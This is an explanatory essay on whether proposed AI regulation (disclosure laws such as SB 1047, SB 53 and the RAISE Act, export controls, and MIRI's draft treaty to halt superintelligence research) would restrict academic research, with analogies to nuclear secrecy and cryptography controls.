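The best-known rating of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 questions about their models, such as what data they used and how they monitor misuse. It does not measure whether a model is safe. The average score in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Neither xAI nor Midjourney shared anything about their models' risks or how they reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

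The fall is partly an effect of the method. The researchers changed some questions and made others stricter, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also cautions. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average would be

(13 × 41 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 50,

so about half of the drop disappears. Some individual companies fell much further than the rest. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while most of the others that scored lower lost fewer than ten.

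Companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a decline, because it does not depend on how the questions are worded. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that did not prepare one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how weak a voluntary promise can be. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. But it released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks when Google published a simplified six-page card, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

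## Do proposals to oversee AI development restrict scientific inquiry?

Google's late model card shows why many safety researchers prefer legal duties to voluntary promises. A duty to report on a finished model hardly affects research. Other measures proposed by safety organisations or governments would affect it much more, and the table ranks these by how direct their effect would be.

| Measure | Who would be bound | What a university group could no longer do |
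|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties for large developers | Companies that train the largest models | Almost nothing that it can afford to do now |
| Licences for large training runs | Anyone who trains above a set amount of computing | Start such a run without permission |
| Limits on open weights | Developers that would otherwise release their models | Study new frontier models on its own computers |
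| Bans on studying or publishing certain methods | Every researcher in the countries concerned | Investigate, teach or publish those methods at any scale |

How many researchers a rule binds also depends on its threshold. Lawmakers usually state this in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves perhaps 40% of that, so the cluster manages

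16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed, a run would take about 500 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in American state laws, and 18 days to reach 10²², above which MIRI wants inspectors to approve runs.

### The dispute over SB 1047

Many academics saw California's SB 1047 as a threat to research, although it contained no licensing requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, which no existing model did. Developers would have had to test such models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, take reasonable care to prevent one, and be able to shut the models down.

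The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) said California's AI bill, SB 1047, was well-intended but would harm the American AI ecosystem, and called it a "death knell" for academic AI. Students learn by studying open-weight models, and she thought programmers would be reluctant to build on a model its developer had to be able to switch off. She accepted that university models fell below the bill's threshold, but said they would cross it if governments invested enough in public research. Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed it, quotes them as calling the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) shared the bill's aims but wanted changes to protect open-source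 developers. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* added that safety research, especially interpretability, depends on open models.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told a member of Congress that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it was in their possession. The duty ended once they released it openly. He also noted that the bill required no licence, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended licensing to Congress, and that it would create a public computing cluster.

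That answers the objection to the "kill switch" but not the worry about liability. A developer could have been liable if it failed to take reasonable care and its model materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would not have been liable if a search engine or weaker model would have served equally well. A company loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, so reasonable care might sometimes mean keeping them private. University groups would then lose access to the model, even though the law placed no duty on them.

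The bill's academic supporters accepted this drawback. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and dozens of others wrote in their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that developers might think harder before releasing a model, and that this "would not be a bad thing". Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped to arrange, argued that a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk from open models is acceptable. Some signatories of the open letter, such as CHAI's executive director, had close ties to safety organisations, but others, such as the law professor Lawrence Lessig, did not. Academics were divided, and neither side's list of names shows what most of them thought.

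Governor Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to harmless uses of a large model. His veto was not meant to protect universities. A law that met his first objection by covering small but dangerous models would bind far more university groups than SB 1047 would have, because the bill's crude size threshold left those groups out.

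### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose information such as their written safety frameworks and serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenues above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the definitions in all three states as materially identical. Some lighter duties apply to anyone who trains a model above the threshold, regardless of revenue.

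New York goes further than California to protect academics. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no such exemption. An earlier version of the New York bill also covered "distilled" models, small models trained to imitate a large one, which a university can afford to make. Legislators removed that provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

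The revenue test protects universities less than it seems to, since a large research university takes in several billion dollars a year. In California, the cost of computing protects them instead. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a public research cluster eventually trained such a model, Li's prediction would come true in part. The researchers would have to publish documents about their model, but they would not need permission to train it or to publish their findings.

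The computing total includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so it is somewhat unclear whether a group that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model must count the original run toward its own total. New York's exemption resolves this question for universities.

### Export controls on knowledge

Export controls can restrict research more directly than disclosure laws, because governments may treat sharing knowledge as an export. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", someone who shares controlled technology with a foreign national needs a licence even if both are in the same laboratory in California. Many doctoral students in American AI laboratories are foreign, so a strict version of this rule would make ordinary supervision illegal without a licence.

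American export regulations have an exclusion for fundamental research. It covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. A professor can therefore explain a new training method to a foreign student before the paper comes out. But if a company gives the professor access to an unreleased model in return for a veto over the paper, the exclusion no longer applies to that work. It also does not cover chips or a company's secret models. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Persuasion by a campaigner for a ban, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to disable both.

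China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to the list of those that firms may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers the weights, source code, architecture and training techniques of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, but four have passed the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", which would make it narrower.

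China's commerce ministry says that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt from the proposed AI export controls. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development and for joint research that uses resources abroad, so firms could go ahead as soon as they had registered.

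The Chinese exemption is weaker than the American exclusion because it protects only what researchers have already published, so it doesn't tell them whether they may publish a new method for the first time. Automatic licensing would solve most of this problem if officials grant licences automatically in practice, but the state would still learn from registration what researchers plan to publish and have a chance to intervene. The draft may also be counterproductive in the short run because, as ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to release large models before the final rules apply.

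### MIRI's draft agreement

Several proposals for international treaties go beyond disclosure and export licences. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder plan, in which a network of state institutes would audit development above a computing threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would restrict research most. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it can continue safely.

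The agreement would set these limits on computing:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers hand over details of code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, though the coalition may allow specialised runs, for example for medicine or safety |
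| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 | Only in a monitored facility |

People could keep using existing models, including many that took more computing to train than the new limit allows. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times the limit.

The limits on research would apply at any scale. They cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A technical body under the coalition would classify such work as "controlled" or "prohibited". Signatory states would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A professor who had found a way to train language models with half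 the computing power could not publish it, set it as a thesis topic or explain it in a lecture. Applied work, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Each country would need an agency to penalise violations. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside risky organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the people who matter most are few, about 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, compared with roughly 70,000 attendees of the top AI conferences. They cite the fines and prison terms in American nuclear law as a precedent, and suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a country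 tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks.

### Why restrict research as well as training?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it unavoidable here because better methods undermine any limit on computing. By the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A monitoring threshold of 16 chips would therefore have to fall to

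16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 chips

after three years to give the same protection, and to 0.2 chips after four. That is about the power of a good home computer. Governments would have to monitor people's homes, give up the halt, or stop the research that was making the chips go further. Scher and colleagues consider the first option morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This argument is good for restricting research during a halt of decades, but much weaker for a short pause. After two years of average progress, the threshold would still be nearly two chips. A training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations using today's methods, which is less than a tenth of the size that American state laws cover. A government that wanted only two years to prepare could probably leave universities free to publish. Scher and colleagues would answer that progress sometimes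 comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. Another jump like that would shorten the time available without much warning.

The agreement also assumes that existing AI systems can do little to advance superintelligence themselves, which may no longer be true. Scher and colleagues wrote that this seemed to be the case in August 2025, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models. They warned that AI able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on how people use existing models, which would be more invasive. In November 2026 METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI. If that is right, a similar agreement today would probably have to monitor scientists who only run models, as well as those who train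 them.

### Academic freedom and abuse of power

The draft's definition of restricted research is broad enough to cover some safety work. It includes methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and the 2017 alignment technique behind ChatGPT might well have qualified. Researchers who cannot tell which work is restricted will tend to avoid anything close to it, especially if the penalty is prison. They could ask the technical body to clarify or change the definition, but the same body would decide on the request, subject to a veto by the American and Chinese governments.

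A ban on publication would also make it harder to tell whether it was still needed. A researcher with evidence that a prohibited method was harmless might be unable to publish it without describing the method, which would be illegal. The coalition could test new models to update its thresholds, but the details would stay secret unless its director-general thought releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. Governments would be asking the public to support a costly policy for decades on evidence that most scientists could not see.

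Another objection is that a ban would prevent beneficial science. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop a vaccine against it. MIRI's exemption for drug discovery partly answers this objection, but the exemption would not help if the best tool for finding vaccines turned out to be a more capable general model, as several companies expect.

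Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever builds a superintelligence that obeys them could gain unrivalled power, and control might rest with one to ten people. This argument supports their agreement over an unregulated race, but not over a milder treaty with audits and a power to pause. Some abuse would also be hard to prevent by treaty. The agreement would give an authoritarian government international approval to keep lists of its AI researchers and question them about their work. The draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would do little to reassure a researcher who fears that state.

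Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement has no immediate prospect of adoption, but some legislators have taken up the idea of a ban. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation with the same aim, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws. A law against building superintelligence need not mention research papers, but if Scher and colleagues are right about how fast methods improve, legislators who pass one will eventually face pressure to restrict papers too.

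### The analogy with nuclear secrecy

American law already allows the government to restrict a whole subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on making nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, unless officials decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies even to someone who has never worked for the government and develops a design alone.

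The main court test of the born-secret rule was inconclusive. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. The Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech, so nobody knows whether an American court would uphold a similar rule for AI.

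The case also shows how hard it is to keep a scientific idea secret once enough of the pieces are public. Few countries have built hydrogen bombs since 1979, but probably more because the materials are hard to make than because the design is secret. AI chips are also scarce and hard to make, which is why MIRI's plan starts with them. But better training methods reduce the number of chips needed, whereas a better bomb design does not remove the need for nuclear fuel. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for the bomb. It is also harder to maintain, because thousands of people already know how to train large models and companies sell the results to the public.

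Cryptography may be a closer comparison. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of encryption software as munitions, and officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents in the field. Academics still developed much of modern cryptography in public, and businesses needed it to trade online. The controls delayed its spread but could not confine it to governments. AI research has the same mix of academic openness and commercial demand.

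The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had cited nuclear research as a precedent in meetings with him that year, telling him that the government had classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. No recording of the meetings is public, and the administration's published policy was less restrictive. In July 2024, a federal agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them at that time, as Representative Zoe Lofgren noted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The administration's January 2025 export rule on model weights did not cover weights that developers had already published. Officials may still have discussed classification in private, but saying that the government could classify this mathematics does not show that it planned to.

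### When should freedom of inquiry give way?

Scientists already accept limits on how they may do research. A doctor testing a drug needs the consent of the people who take it, however valuable the knowledge would be. A training run that could cause a catastrophe would expose everyone to a risk they haven't agreed to. On this view, a legal limit on the largest runs is no more an attack on inquiry than the rules on drug trials are.

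The whole world cannot consent to an experiment in the way a patient can. If everyone had a veto, one frightened person could stop any research with a remote chance of doing harm. A ban also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. Someone with an incurable disease might die during a 20-year halt because nobody was allowed to build the AI that would have found a treatment. Consent therefore cannot settle by itself whether to allow the research. That decision also depends on how likely and how large the harms are on each side, and on whether they can be undone.

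People disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and few people would dispute that. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, only 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Newsom wanted regulation to follow empirical evidence. That is reasonable for most technologies, but if the first clear evidence of a danger could be the catastrophe itself, governments have to act on weaker evidence or not at all.

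Restricting a training run is easier to justify than restricting a paper. Only a few organisations can afford a training run, and it creates a system that may do harm directly. A paper does harm only if someone uses it, and a rule against publishing it binds everyone in the field, including people who could show that the rule was a mistake. Before banning a method, a government should therefore have much stronger evidence than it would need to license a large run, and should show that limits on computing would not be enough.

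Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research that banned certain experiments with dangerous organisms but let safer ones continue. The biologists understood the risks best, but they also had careers at stake, and the public that bore the risks had little say. The American government relaxed its rules within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

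An elected legislature has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, but the risks of advanced AI cross borders. Under MIRI's draft, the governments of the United States and China would at first decide for everyone, although most of the world's people live in neither country and China's citizens cannot vote their leaders out. Both governments would review the agreement every three years, but they would have to agree on any fundamental change, so either could keep the research ban in force after most scientists had concluded that lifting it was safe.
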